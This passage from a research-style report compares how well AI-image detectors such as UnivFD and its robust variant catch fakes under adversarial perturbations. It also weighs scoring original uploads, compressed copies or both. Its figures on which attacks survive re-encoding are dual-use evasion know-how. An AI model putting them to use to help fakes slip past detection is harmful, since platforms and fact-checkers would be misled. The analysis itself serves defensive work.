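|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD, unperturbed | 91.4 | 89.5 | 89.7 |
| UnivFD-R2, unperturbed | 88.3 | 85.8 | 84.1 |
| UnivFD-R4, unperturbed | 84.4 | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| UnivFD, diverse-input attack | 0.1 | 6.0 | 47.9 |
| UnivFD-R2, diverse-input attack | 60.5 | 75.7 | 72.8 |
| UnivFD-R4, diverse-input attack | 72.2 | 77.2 | 74.5 |

Medium degradation helped UnivFD-R4 under attack, raising its score by 5.0 points, though it lowered the score on unperturbed images by 1.8 points. After that processing, the perturbations still lowered its AUROC by 5.4 points, compared with 83.5 points for the ordinary UnivFD. High degradation reversed part of the gain, and the score rose and fell in the same way under all five attacks. The paper's text gives slightly higher scores for UnivFD-R4 under the diverse-input attack (75.7 and 78.3), but the pattern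 is the same.

UnivFD-R4, the robust version, scored 7.0 points lower in AUROC on clean images than the ordinary version. After medium degradation, with false alarms held at 5 per cent, it caught 51.1 per cent of unperturbed fakes, against 60.9 per cent for the ordinary version. It caught 35.9 per cent of fakes with the diverse-input perturbation, while the ordinary version caught none. On these figures, the robust version catches more fakes overall once about a fifth of them carry such a perturbation.

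That estimate assumes that attackers do not adapt. Mavali and colleagues reused the attacks from their main tests, which relied on ordinary detectors as surrogates. An attacker who computed perturbations on RobustCLIP itself and sampled the degradation with EOT would probably do better. The JPEG defences of 2016 to 2018 also looked much stronger before attackers took them into account.

### Scoring the original upload, the copy or both

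A platform has both the file the user uploaded and the compressed copy it publishes, so it can run a detector on either. The uploaded file contains more of the generator's traces, but it also contains the whole perturbation. Fact-checkers and other users usually have only the compressed copy.

The tests by Mavali and colleagues allow a rough comparison if we treat their undegraded images as originals and their images with medium degradation as published copies. The table gives the average share of fakes that the four ordinary detectors caught at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

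| Images | Original | Re-encoded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 59.7% | 48.5% |
| Single-surrogate PGD | 18.2% | 19.6% |
| Ensemble attack | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Diverse-input attack | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Universal attack | 0.2% | 11.8% |
| Query attack | 31.9% | 21.9% |

Scoring only the copy would lose 11.2 points on unperturbed fakes. It would gain 11.6 points against the universal attack and almost nothing against the others, except the query attack, where it would do worse than the original. Scoring only the copy would be better than scoring only the original if at least roughly half of all fakes carried a universal perturbation, or if about 85 per cent carried one from the ensemble attack.

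The calculation would be somewhat different on a real platform, where most photographs carry no perturbation and many uploads undergo less than medium degradation. Scoring the platform's copy might therefore harm detection less, but also remove less of the perturbation.

A platform could score both the original and the compressed file and flag an image if either looks fake. This would keep most of the advantage of scoring the original and catch some perturbations that fail after compression. An attacker would need one perturbation that works before and after compression, which Liu and colleagues achieved on Facebook against an object classifier. But the second test adds false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 5 per cent of real photographs and the errors are independent, the two together wrongly flag 9.75 per cent, so the platform would have to raise both thresholds to compensate and would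 lose some detections.

A platform could also look for images whose scores differ unusually between the two files, since compression removes the effect of a fragile perturbation. It would first have to measure how much the scores of ordinary images change, because a detector such as NPR reacts strongly to JPEG even without an attack. This check would miss the diverse-input perturbations, which kept nearly all of their effect after compression. None of these studies tested a rule that combines the two scores.

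The original has another advantage, because the perturbation itself can be evidence of tampering. RDD, one of the detectors that Demchenko and colleagues attacked, has an optional second score that measures how well a generator's denoising network handles the image's compact code. On 100 Midjourney images, this score was close to useless for unperturbed fakes but became more reliable as the perturbation grew. The improvement was clear for the attack on the compact code and much weaker for the other. Demchenko and colleagues did not repeat this test after compression, but compression would probably remove some of the signal along with the perturbation.

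Keeping the original also helps if the platform tests it again months or years later. Carlini and Farid point out that the defender may know the forger's methods by then. A copy that has lost its traces gives a later detector less evidence.

The user may have saved an uploaded "original" from another site, though, in which case its traces may already be gone. Scoring it before the platform compresses it cannot restore them. In Gushchin and colleagues' tests, repeated compression caused large losses even at its mildest setting.
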